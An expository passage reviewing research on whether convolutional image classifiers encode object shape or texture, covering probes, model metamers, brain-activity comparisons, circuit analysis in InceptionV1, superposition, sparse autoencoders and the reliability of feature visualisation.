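Finally, they test the probe on images it was not trained on. If it does much better than guessing, the layer's activity contains information about shape that a weighted sum can extract. The restriction to weighted sums matters because the pixels of a photograph also contain the object's shape. A powerful enough decoder could recover the shape from the pixels, so its success would show little about the network.

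Hermann and colleagues used the cue-conflict images to train probes on networks that had learned from ImageNet. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes identified the shape in 77.9% of cases and the texture in 65.6%. In ResNet-50's final grid, they identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%. ResNet-50's own labels had matched the shape on only 11.7% of such images, so its activity carried far more information about shape than its labels suggested. The probes had an advantage, however, because they trained on conflict images and the network had trained on photographs.

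Both networks lost some of this information near the output. Probe accuracy on shape fell through AlexNet's last layers, and in ResNet-50 it fell when the network averaged its grid. Part of ResNet-50's loss occurs because averaging discards positions. A probe on the full grid can weight the same feature differently at the top left and the bottom right, so it can use the object's layout.

Even when the last layer receives the information, successful decoding doesn't show that the network uses it. The probe has its own weights, which can draw on activity that the later layers don't use. Showing that the network uses the information requires removing it from the activity and checking whether the labels change. A probe can also succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with what the network learned.

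### What an untrained network already contains

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran probes on networks with random weights. They generated 100,000 artificial images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours in every possible way. Probes on the upper layers of an untrained AlexNet or ResNet-50 could identify all three properties well above chance, with colour the easiest and texture the hardest. They also tested Navon figures, which are large letters made of small ones. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified both the large and the small letter over 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for ResNet-50 and 4.3% for guessing.

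A network with random weights still computes thousands of different functions of the image, and some of them happen to vary with shape. A probe's score on a trained network should therefore be compared with its score on an untrained one. AlexNet's architecture may account for a good deal of its 77.9% on the conflict images, but Navon figures are too different from those images to show how much.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify one of the three properties while the other two varied independently. Training made the relevant property easier to read from the network's activity and the others harder, although accuracy for those stayed above chance. When two properties both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Surprisingly, the less favoured property was sometimes harder to read than it had been before any training.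 When a network learns to rely on another cue instead of shape, its activity may therefore carry less shape information, in addition to shape having less influence on its answers.

On these images, the networks relied more on shape than on texture, the opposite of what usually happens with ImageNet. Their order of preference matched how easily probes could read each property before training. The networks therefore seem to have favoured whatever their random starting weights made easiest to extract, which fits the earlier account of shortcuts in terms of availability. Whether texture is the easiest property to extract depends on the images. Here each texture was a fine pattern at a random angle, while the shape could be up to 128 pixels wide.

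### Shape and texture units, stage by stage

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated what share of ResNet-50's units encode each cue. They took photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection in which people have marked the region of every object, and repainted each one in five textures. Two versions of one photograph share a shape, while two different objects repainted in the same way share a texture. For each unit, they calculated the correlation $r$ between its activities $u_n$ and $v_n$ for the two members of pair $n$, over many pairs:

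$$r = \frac{\sum_n (u_n - \bar u)(v_n - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_n (u_n - \bar u)^2 \; \sum_n (v_n - \bar v)^2}}$$

Here $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the averages over all pairs. A unit that responds to shape should have a high correlation over the pairs that share a shape. Islam and colleagues summed the correlations of all the units in a stage, separately for shape and texture, and used softmax to convert the two totals and a fixed baseline into shares. In the last stage, this gave 349 shape units and 692 texture units out of 2,048, with the rest assigned to neither. These numbers are estimated shares, not counts of individually identified units.

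The team also trained two small read-out modules on each frozen stage, one to mark which pixels belonged to an object and one to give each pixel its category. The score is the area where the marked and true regions overlap, as a percentage of their combined area.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Shape units | Texture units | Score for object region | Score for region and category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 44.7 | 4.6 |
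| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 70.6 | 50.9 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that a ResNet-50 holds a surprising amount of shape information at every stage but connects it with object categories only near the end of the network. Training on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ordinary photographs changed the shares of shape and texture information mainly in the last two stages. In the final stage, the shape share rose to 26.2% and the texture share fell to 23.3%.

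The results for BagNets suggest that the unit counts overstate how much shape information the networks encode. The smallest BagNet can't respond to anything more than 9 pixels wide, yet the same method assigns it 276 shape units. Those units can hardly encode the form of an object. They presumably respond to short edges, which also survive repainting. ResNet-50 has 349 shape units, only 73 more, so most of them may also be responding to short edges.

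*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) repeated the estimate on a large pool of models. Shape accounted for about 18–27% of the units and texture for 21–32%. The two shares correlated at −0.91, and each gain in shape came with an equal loss in texture. The method forces some trade-off because the shares must add up to 100%, but if only the shape totals had varied, texture would have lost roughly a third of what shape gained. Models with more shape units therefore do seem to encode less texture.

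The region scores are also ambiguous. With a three-layer read-out module, the frozen ImageNet network scored 79.8, close to the 82.2 of a network trained end to end for the task and well above the 58.0 of one with random weights. But a module could find a leopard by marking the spotted pixels, without using its outline. On repainted photographs, the ImageNet network scored only 45.7 for region and 8.5 for region and category together, while a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 60.3 and 26.4.

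In a further experiment, Islam and colleagues let the read-out module use only the units most specific to shape or only those most specific to texture. The module produced better regions from texture units in the network trained on ImageNet, and from shape units in the one trained on Stylized-ImageNet. This intervention changes only what the read-out module receives, so it doesn't show how the network itself assigns labels.

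### Whether convolutional networks can learn arrangement

Probes can also miss information that is present, because they learn whatever cue is enough for their training task. When Baker and colleagues retrained the last layer of several networks on plain squares and circles, the new layer classified the shapes by the local form of their sides. This shows that the local cue was easier to read from the frozen features, but those features could still have contained the overall layout of the sides.

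Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested the role of arrangement more directly. They trained base networks whose units had receptive fields between 11 and 227 pixels wide. They then froze each base network, removed its last layer and fed its final grid of features into a second network that could combine information from the whole picture. The second network received the grid either intact or with its features moved to new positions by a fixed random reordering. Because this scrambling happens after the base network has processed the picture, it doesn't create the seams that complicate tests with cut-up photographs.

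The experiments used about 75,000 sketches in 125 categories, 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and ImageNet. On the sketches, which have no texture, the second network raised accuracy considerably when the base network's receptive fields were small, and scrambling the features reduced the gain. On the animal photographs and ImageNet, the gain was small, and scrambling the features eliminated it. A second network of the same depth that couldn't combine neighbouring positions hardly helped on any of the three datasets, so the improvement didn't come simply from adding layers.

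When Farahat and colleagues scrambled the features only at the test stage, the effect varied widely between categories. They divided each category's score after scrambling by its score before. With the smallest receptive fields, this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across ImageNet. Zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed were among the least affected categories, and water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. A single figure for how much the network relies on arrangement therefore averages over very different cases.

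Convolutional networks can evidently learn spatial relations when doing so helps with the task. But the relations don't seem to extend over whole objects. Even with sketches, widening the base network's receptive fields beyond 47 pixels, or about 4% of the picture's area, had a limited effect. Farahat and colleagues suggest that features of intermediate size work best for naming categories. A template for a whole horse would seldom respond to anything else but would miss most horses in other poses, while a short edge occurs in every horse and in nearly everything else. If they are right, a larger network or a wider receptive field won't produce a preference for global shape while the task is to name categories.

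The second network was a new one trained for the experiment, so the result is evidence about what convolution can learn and only indirect evidence about an ordinary ResNet-50. Studies of drawings provide related evidence, though. *The representation of object drawings and sketches* (2020) reports that a network trained on photographs can recognise drawings using features from its early and middle layers, once some of its other layers have been retrained on drawings. Farahat and colleagues cite a later study in which photographs, drawings and sketches of the same things produced increasingly similar patterns of activity towards the end of an untrained network. After training on ImageNet, the similarity peaked in the middle layers and then dropped. This suggests that late layers handle drawings badly because of training rather than architecture.

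### Model metamers

A probe looks for information that a layer has kept. To study what a layer discards, researchers use model metamers, artificial images that produce the same activity in that layer as a given photograph. The usual procedure starts from noise and adjusts the pixels of the new image $x'$ a little at a time to reduce its distance from the photograph $x$ in layer $\ell$:

$$\lVert h_\ell(x') - h_\ell(x)\rVert^2$$

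Everything after layer $\ell$ depends only on that layer's activity, so a perfect match guarantees the same label.

Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers from successive layers of over a dozen networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), metamers from early layers were still somewhat recognisable. Those from deep layers looked like noise, and people classified them hardly better than the 6% expected from guessing. The same happened with sound metamers from two networks trained to recognise 793 spoken words. Feather and colleagues tried to make the metamers more recognisable through self-supervised training, training on Stylized-ImageNet, removing fine detail and adversarial training. Adversarial training helped most, but people still recognised the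 metamers less well than the networks did.

A late layer can respond in the same way to a photograph of a cat and to a metamer of that photograph, which people see as noise. This limits what probes can prove. Any probe on that layer must produce the same output for both images, so a probe that classifies the shape in the photograph as "cat" will do the same for an image in which nobody can see a cat. The probe must detect something that correlates with the cat's shape in ordinary pictures, but that isn't necessarily the shape itself.

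How much the noise itself reveals is harder to say. An enormous number of images may produce nearly the same late activity as the photograph, and the procedure returns one of them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search, whose images ended up further from the original photograph than metamers do. For ordinary networks, other networks nevertheless classified the late-layer images from this search far more accurately than they classified late-layer metamers. (The observers were networks, so this doesn't show that people would do better too.)

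*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but finds that matching several networks at once, by switching between them every few steps, can produce natural-looking images. Much of the strangeness therefore seems to come from quirks of individual networks, and the features they share constrain the image much more. In *MAME*, which used people's judgements to guide the search, high-level features even matched human perception better than low-level ones did. These results suggest that late layers do contain information people would recognise, although they also respond to many unrecognisable images as they would to natural ones.

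### Comparison with activity in the brain

Recordings of brain activity don't support a neat contrast between a human visual system that encodes global shape and networks that encode texture. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner compared responses to natural images of objects with responses to synthesised images that contained similar features in scrambled arrangements. Activity in category-selective regions of the cortex, which most researchers regard as the basis of object perception, distinguished one category from another, but not the natural images from the scrambled ones. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to arrangement. Yet people notice the scrambling at once, so the brain must have the information, either elsewhere or in a form that this analysis of those regions didn't detect.

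This could explain why networks predict brain activity rather well despite recognising objects so differently from people. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 57 people as they passively viewed 200 photographs, a texture version of each and a version with the background removed. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second. The team calculated how much the activity differed between each pair of images, did the same for the layers of five networks, and used the networks' differences to predict those in the brain.

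The networks predicted people's scalp recordings best when people were looking at textures. When people looked at the original photographs, features the networks extracted from the textures predicted the recordings almost as well as features extracted from the photographs. All five networks, including a vision transformer, showed this pattern. It suggests that much of the match between the networks and the recordings comes from image properties that remain when the object is no longer recognisable. It doesn't show that people recognise objects by texture, because they had no task and the recordings reflect far more than recognition. The textures were also generated with a network, VGG-19, so they preserve the features that kind of network extracts.

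Researchers have widely taken the success of neural networks at predicting neural responses as evidence that brains and networks share the computations behind object recognition. If so, networks that recognise objects more accurately should also predict the brain better, but they don't reliably do so. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) addresses this discrepancy and attributes the match to texture-like representations that networks and brains share. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* offers another explanation, attributing the match in scalp recordings to the separation of objects from their backgrounds. It used over 82,000 trials from ten people, along with networks trained on images that made this separation easier or harder.

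In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, two image generators, one favouring texture and the other whole objects, produced pictures step by step, guided by the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. At one site in the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in object recognition, the object generator eventually produced a dark, rounded thing with an orange-red centre. The texture generator produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red patch in the same place, and the site responded equally strongly to both. Many sites in the back part of this area behaved this way, apparently responding to a local pattern rather than an entire object.

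A network can also predict neurons' responses well and still have features that the neurons lack. In March 2026, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada published a test of how well networks predict neurons and how well neurons predict networks' features. They recorded from 288 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques and used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, as Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) reports. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons couldn't predict many of the networks' features. Each monkey's neurons predicted the other's, so the method probably didn't cause the mismatch. Networks that had more capacity or were trained for a single task had more features that the neurons couldn't predict. The features that matched the neurons were also better predictors of how people and monkeys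 performed on the same recognition tasks.

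## Units and circuits in convolutional networks

Probes and brain recordings describe a whole layer of a network or a whole region of cortex. Researchers can also study a single unit by working out what activates it and following the weights that lead into and out of it. Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI spent thousands of hours doing this, partly because of the debate about texture. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a sceptical literature according to which networks respond mainly or only to texture, local structure or imperceptible patterns. This literature includes the cue-conflict experiment, BagNets and the work on non-robust features. Olah and his colleagues thought many of these papers were more careful than their reputation suggested, but found that the belief that networks understand nothing beyond texture had become quite common.

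Some researchers think units are hard to interpret partly because people have no clear words for the difference between an object detector and a detector for a texture that usually accompanies the object. A unit that responds to dogs and a unit that responds to dog fur will both be active for almost any photograph of a Samoyed. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, gives the example of a unit that was active for pictures of dogs' heads. It could have been detecting heads, snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads.

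The weights can help to tell these possibilities apart. In a simple convolutional layer, the activity of unit $j$ at position $p$ is

$$a_j(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i \sum_d W_{ij}(d)\, a_i(p+d)\Big)$$

where $a_i(p+d)$ is the activity of unit $i$ in the layer below, at an offset $d$ from that position, and $b_j$ is a constant. For a fur detector, one would expect the weights from lower-level fur units to be about the same at every offset, since fur looks the same everywhere. For a head detector, the weights from eye units should be positive where the eyes belong and small or negative elsewhere. Olah and colleagues use the word *circuit* for a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

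Most of their examples come from InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which favoured texture in the cue-conflict experiment. Its main layers run from 3a to 5b. Researchers refer to a unit by its layer and number, so the possible head detector is 4b:409.

### Feature visualisation

The team's basic tool was feature visualisation, which produces an image that makes a chosen unit as active as possible:

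$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x\; a_j(x)$$

The program starts with noise and adjusts the pixels a little at a time to raise one unit's activity. The search for model metamers works in much the same way, but it aims to match the activity that a photograph produces. In practice researchers add constraints, such as requiring that the image still excite the unit after small transformations, because the result tends to be hard to interpret without them.

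A photograph that activates a unit contains many irrelevant things, whereas everything in a visualisation is there because it raised the unit's activity. The visualisation for 4b:409 showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head, so Olah concluded that the unit responds to something more like a dog's head than to fur alone. But the method only finds what drives a unit to extreme activity, which is rare in ordinary photographs. In those photographs, the same unit could respond weakly to something quite different. The team therefore checked visualisations against other evidence, most thoroughly for a family of ten units in layer 3b.

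### Curve detectors

These ten units respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, about a quarter of the width of the input image. Each prefers a different orientation. Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the optimisation explicitly rewarded varied images.

The team next tested unit 3b:379 on photographs. It was active in about 11% of cases, and the photographs that excited it most included many clocks, which could have made it look like a clock detector. A member of the team sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images without a curve, without seeing how active the unit had been. The images that excited the unit strongly were nearly all curves. Weak activity was much less informative. Strong responses are so rare that most images with a curve probably excited the unit weakly or not at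 all, although labelling errors may account for part of this. When the team weighted each image by its contribution to the unit's average activity, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

That leaves 45% for other things. The team traced which lower-level units had caused the unexplained responses and found faint curves that the labeller had missed in many of the images. This is plausible, but the check favours the team's own hypothesis, since nobody searched as carefully for other patterns.

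Drawings gave cleaner evidence because the team could control them exactly. Some drawn curves raised a unit's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average. As the team rotated a curve, one unit's activity fell and its neighbour's rose, and together the family of units covered nearly all orientations. Angles also excited the units, but less than curves did, and rounding the corner strengthened the response. Changes in brightness and colour made little difference, and the team describes the units as largely insensitive to texture too. If that holds for repainted photographs, the line of a cat's back should excite the same units whether it is covered in fur or elephant skin, though the wrinkles in the skin would excite others.

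The tests also showed that barely visible changes in the orientation or curvature of a drawn line could shift a unit's activity by several standard deviations. The team therefore calls the curve detectors fragile, and found the same problem in simple edge detectors near the start of the network. A unit can thus respond to the right feature across a wide range of images and still be sensitive to tiny changes. The curve detectors also respond more when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve. One of several suggested reasons is that this helps the network detect fur. If so, even a unit that detects contours would carry some information about texture.

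The weights fit this account. Each curve detector in 3b gets its input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer below. The weights from an earlier detector with a similar orientation form a five-by-five grid, with the positive values along a curve. A short piece of contour at any point on that curve increases the curve detector's activity if it points in the right direction. Pieces that curve the opposite way reduce that activity.

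In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested their understanding of InceptionV1's curve detectors by building artificial ones, setting the weights by hand with a short program and no training. The copy has hundreds of units in five layers and around 50,000 weights. Its curve detectors respond to drawn curves of different radii and orientations in much the same way as the originals, though they are less tolerant of different colours and textures. This proves that the proposed method is enough to detect curves, but the original network may do more than this, because the copy leaves out many small weights whose role nobody has explained.

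Curve detectors are strong evidence against the claim that networks register only texture, but they provide much less evidence about global shape. A curve with a radius of 60 pixels might be the rim of a wheel or a dog's curled tail, both of which are local shapes. A network full of curve detectors could still rely on short stretches of contour, as VGG-19 seemed to in Baker and colleagues' experiments.

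A less intuitive family of units uses contrasts in texture as evidence of shape. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in layer 3a that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. This contrast often marks the edge of an object, especially when the background is out of focus, and later boundary detectors use these units. A filter that smooths a dog's coat could therefore also weaken the evidence for its outline, which is another reason to be cautious about experiments meant to remove only texture.

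### Cars and dog heads

Testing whether a network registers the arrangement of parts requires looking at later layers. Olah and colleagues found a unit in layer 4c that responds to cars. It receives positive weights from window detectors at the top of its receptive field and from wheel detectors at the bottom.

As an invented example, suppose wheels add 1 to the unit's activity when they are in the lower half and subtract 0.5 when they are in the upper half, while windows add 1 in the upper half and subtract 0.5 in the lower half. A normal car gives a total of 2. The same parts upside down give −1, which the unit turns into zero. A unit with equal weights in every position would respond equally to both. The shape hypothesis depends on units like the car detector, whose weights vary with position.

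The more elaborate circuit for dogs' heads spans four layers and has two mirror-image pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other until the last step, where units combine them and respond to a head facing either direction. Some intermediate units respond to a head joined to a neck, and their weights from the head detectors are positive only on the side where the head belongs. The weights from the two pathways to the final units also differ, so that the snouts line up at the same point.

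This surprised Olah and colleagues, because a much cruder method could have worked. A unit that added up eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement would have detected most dogs. They also note that parts of the head influence the later detectors through more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways. The final units may therefore also respond to some extent to a jumble of parts.

The best evidence that the arrangement affects the network's answers comes from Olah's talk. When the team removed the unit for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right. Because the team changed the network, the result supports a causal claim that a probe could not. But Olah gives no figures for how many labels changed, or for the damage done by removing another unit with similar activity.

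Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found related features with a newer method. In layer 4b, some features responded to animals facing left, some to animals facing right, and some to animals in one part of the picture. Bozoukov deleted the activity of such features and looked for what changed most in the next layer. The left-facing and right-facing features both led to a feature for animals' faces in 4c, which led to features in 4d for dogs' legs and for dogs with fluffy white fur. This is only one example, but it suggests that information about layout and fur can belong to the same circuit.

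These circuits encode the relative positions of parts, but only over limited distances. The head detectors respond to how the eyes, snout and neck fit together, but none of the published examples relates the head to the legs and tail. This could explain why networks did so well on Baker and Elder's "Frankensteins", the animal silhouettes with the lower half reversed. The cut usually leaves the head attached to the neck, so a unit that detects that combination would probably respond as strongly as it does to the intact silhouette.

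### Units with several meanings

Many units have more than one meaning, and Olah and colleagues call these units *polysemantic*. Unit 4e:55, for example, responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Visualisations of the unit show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, rather than some subtle property they share. Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to read, because if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

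The car circuit offers a clue to how polysemantic units form. Layer 4c has a unit that responds to cars and, as far as Olah and colleagues could find, to nothing else. The next layer spreads this information over several units that respond mostly to dogs. The researchers named this mixing of features *superposition* and suggested that it saves units. As long as dogs and cars seldom appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

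The geometry behind this is fairly simple. Let each feature $i$ have a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in the space of the layer's activities, and let $a_i$ be its strength in a given image. The layer's activity is the sum $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. To read feature $j$, a later unit takes the product of $h$ with the direction $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The second term is interference from other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with $n$ units can have at most $n$ such directions.

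A layer with two units can represent three features, such as cars, dogs and printed text, as directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is then −0.5, so an image containing only a car gives readings of 1 for "car" and −0.5 for each of the others. Replacing negative values with zero removes this interference. If the image contains a car and a dog, the readings for both fall to 0.5. Superposition therefore causes little interference when few features are active at once, and more when an unusual picture combines things that rarely appear together.

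Some networks can't avoid overlap between categories at the output. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18 computes 1,000 category scores from only 512 numbers. ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers at that stage, so the count alone doesn't force its categories to overlap, although similar categories may still share directions.

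### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and not single units, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to rewrite a layer's activity $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large set. In a common form, it computes

$$z = \max(0,\; W_e h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_d z$$

and its training reduces

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

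The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in $z$, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few features for each image. The columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions. Researchers then interpret each feature as they would a unit, by looking at photographs that excite it and producing a visualisation.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's first five main stages, with two to eight times as many features as units. The ten known curve detectors had left gaps, ranges of orientation to which no unit responded strongly. The autoencoder found curve features that closely matched the known units, and others that filled several of the gaps. The features that filled gaps were spread over units that nobody had classed as curve detectors.

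The autoencoder also split some polysemantic units. Olah's team had found units that respond to curves in two very different orientations. For one of them, 3b:359, the autoencoder returned a feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. The third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, which supports that suspicion.

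Another unit, 3b:376, responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to divide it into a general boundary feature and a feature for boundaries with fur, both with the same orientation. The original unit would be hard to classify as either a shape unit or a texture unit. Counts of shape and texture units, such as Islam and colleagues', may therefore miss information that lies in combinations of units.

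Gorton presents these as examples and does not claim to have shown how common they are. In the two deepest layers, the autoencoders covered only one of several parallel branches, and later experiments showed that many features span branches. More generally, an autoencoder's settings influence how many features it finds. With a large set and a weak penalty, it may split one feature into several that the network never treats separately. The fur boundary and the plain boundary could be two real features or one that the autoencoder has split.

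### Superposition and adversarial examples

Interference between features may explain adversarial examples. Suppose that 100 unrelated features each have a direction whose dot product with the "cat" direction is 0.05. If a change to the image raises each of these features by 0.1, no single feature changes much, but together they add 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for "cat". Ordinary photographs rarely push so many overlapping features in the same direction, but an attacker can search for a pattern that does.

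Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, using toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They couldn't control superposition in a real network, so they compared ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training and found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust ones more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, which is reasonable but indirect.

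If they are right, the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found would consist partly of many small changes in useful features that overlap with the target. In an artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best possible alteration from the overlap between features. A standard attack found nearly the same one, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The rate at which an attack on one network also fooled another rose from 5% to 98% when the two had arranged their features alike. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only possible cause.

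Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained results that don't fit the simplest version of this account. They measure superposition with a sparse autoencoder. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all the activity in the autoencoder, the effective number of features and the amount of superposition in a layer of $N$ units are

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

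Four features with equal shares of the activity count as four effective features. If one has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, they count as 1.2. A value of $\psi$ above 1 means that the layer has more effective features than units.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes reduces superposition and sometimes increases it. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability to attacks, the training should always reduce it. In networks with only two categories to distinguish, the number of effective features rose, at most doubling. With ten categories, it fell by up to 60%. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many.

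Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18s may not contradict this. They were trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and is a much harder task for a network of that size, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a reduction there. The two teams also measured superposition differently. Bereska and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, and that establishing superposition's effect on robustness would require changing it directly. So far there is good evidence that interference *can* make a network vulnerable, but not much evidence about how much it contributes in ordinary image classifiers. Interference also isn't needed to explain the leopard-print sofa, since its spots are plainly visible.

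### Errors predicted from the inside

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) predicted InceptionV1's errors by examining its internal activity. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the activity at one random position in each. They then arranged the records on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into cells. For each cell, they averaged the activity and used feature visualisation to turn the average into a small picture. In the atlas, pictures of fur lie near pictures of animals' heads, and pictures of sand gradually give way to pictures of water.

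For each cell they also estimated which categories it supports. The contribution of an activity $h$ to the score $s_c$ of category $c$ is approximately

$$h \cdot \nabla_h s_c$$

which multiplies each unit's activity by the rate at which the score rises with it. By comparing two similar categories, the team could then look for cells that favoured one over the other for no good reason.

In the comparison of grey whales with great white sharks, one cell supported the label "great white shark" but supported "baseball" even more. The feature apparently responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. This suggested that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale might make the network label it "great white shark". When the team pasted a small picture of a baseball onto such a photograph, the network's top label did change to "great white shark".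 With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

A similar comparison of snorkellers with scuba divers showed that the network recognises air tanks partly with a feature for steam locomotives. A feature for noodles distinguished woks from frying pans, probably because more of the woks in the training photographs contained noodles. Noodles lowered the score of the original category less than the baseball did, and the atlas had also shown a smaller difference between the two categories for the noodle feature.

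The team then tested ten such patches for each comparison on 1,000 photographs of the relevant category. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two out of five photographs. Choosing the best corner and size for each photograph raised this to about half. The team also compared the patches with squares of random noise to check that the effect didn't come only from covering part of the object.

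These results are striking because the team predicted the confusions before testing for them, without searching the pixels for a weakness. But the team chose comparisons that looked promising, reports that many others reveal nothing useful, and used one network and photographs from its training set. The success rate therefore does not show how often such confusions occur in ordinary use. Patches that a computer designs for the purpose work much more reliably.

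The baseball experiment supports the idea that local evidence can add up to the wrong label regardless of the object's form, since the whale kept its shape throughout. But the atlas can't show whether the network also uses the arrangement of parts. In layer 4d, the evidence for "fireboat" comes from separate cells for windows, cranes and water. Each cell averages the activity at single positions from many photographs, so the method doesn't record whether the crane was above the water.

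### Can one trust the visualisations?

Much of this work depends on feature visualisation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested its reliability in *Don't trust your eyes*, first by building networks that produce misleading visualisations. They added a few units to InceptionV1, including one that tells photographs from synthetic images. When the input is a photograph, the altered output unit responds as the original did, for example to feathers. When the input is synthetic, it responds to doughnuts instead. The visualisation is itself synthetic, so it shows doughnuts, although the unit ignores them in photographs. With a small change, the team could make visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

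The deception required tampering with a network, and nobody had tampered with Olah's, so it proves only that a visualisation can misrepresent a unit's normal behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested unaltered networks, with more worrying results. If a visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units across the layers as photographs of cats do. They found that networks process visualisations and photographs along largely different paths. They also proved that no one can guarantee that feature visualisation is reliable without already knowing a good deal about the network. They still consider it a useful tool, but not an explanation of how networks process natural images.

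This does little to weaken the evidence for the curve detectors, which also includes drawings, labelled photographs, weights and a working copy. It matters more for the dog's head. The conclusion about 4b:409 in Olah's talk relied on a visualisation, and reading a circuit in the later layers depends on knowing what the units below respond to, which is also often learned from visualisations. The Activation Atlas is an intermediate case, because its pictures may be misleading but the predictions drawn from it held up when the team tested them with ordinary photographs.

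### How far the examples generalise

Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well. The share was about 80% in the early layers, so most of the units they didn't understand were in the later layers, where evidence about whole objects would have to be. Even a well-studied unit can be hard to label. Unit 4a:406 looked like a curve detector with unexplained responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from the side.

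*Zoom In* proposes that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50, and in networks trained on photographs of places, but they call this evidence anecdotal. They also note that a fur detector in one network may correlate closely with a dog detector in another, even though the two detect different things.

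Later researchers have automated the search for circuits. According to *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), researchers who study vision networks have mostly looked for important units or features, while those who study language models now trace individual connections. A program typically takes photographs of one category and keeps the units that matter most for them. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) identify a serious weakness in this method, which is that swapping a few photographs for equally good ones can change the circuit it finds. For example, a circuit for crocodiles found using pictures taken on land may fail on crocodiles in water.

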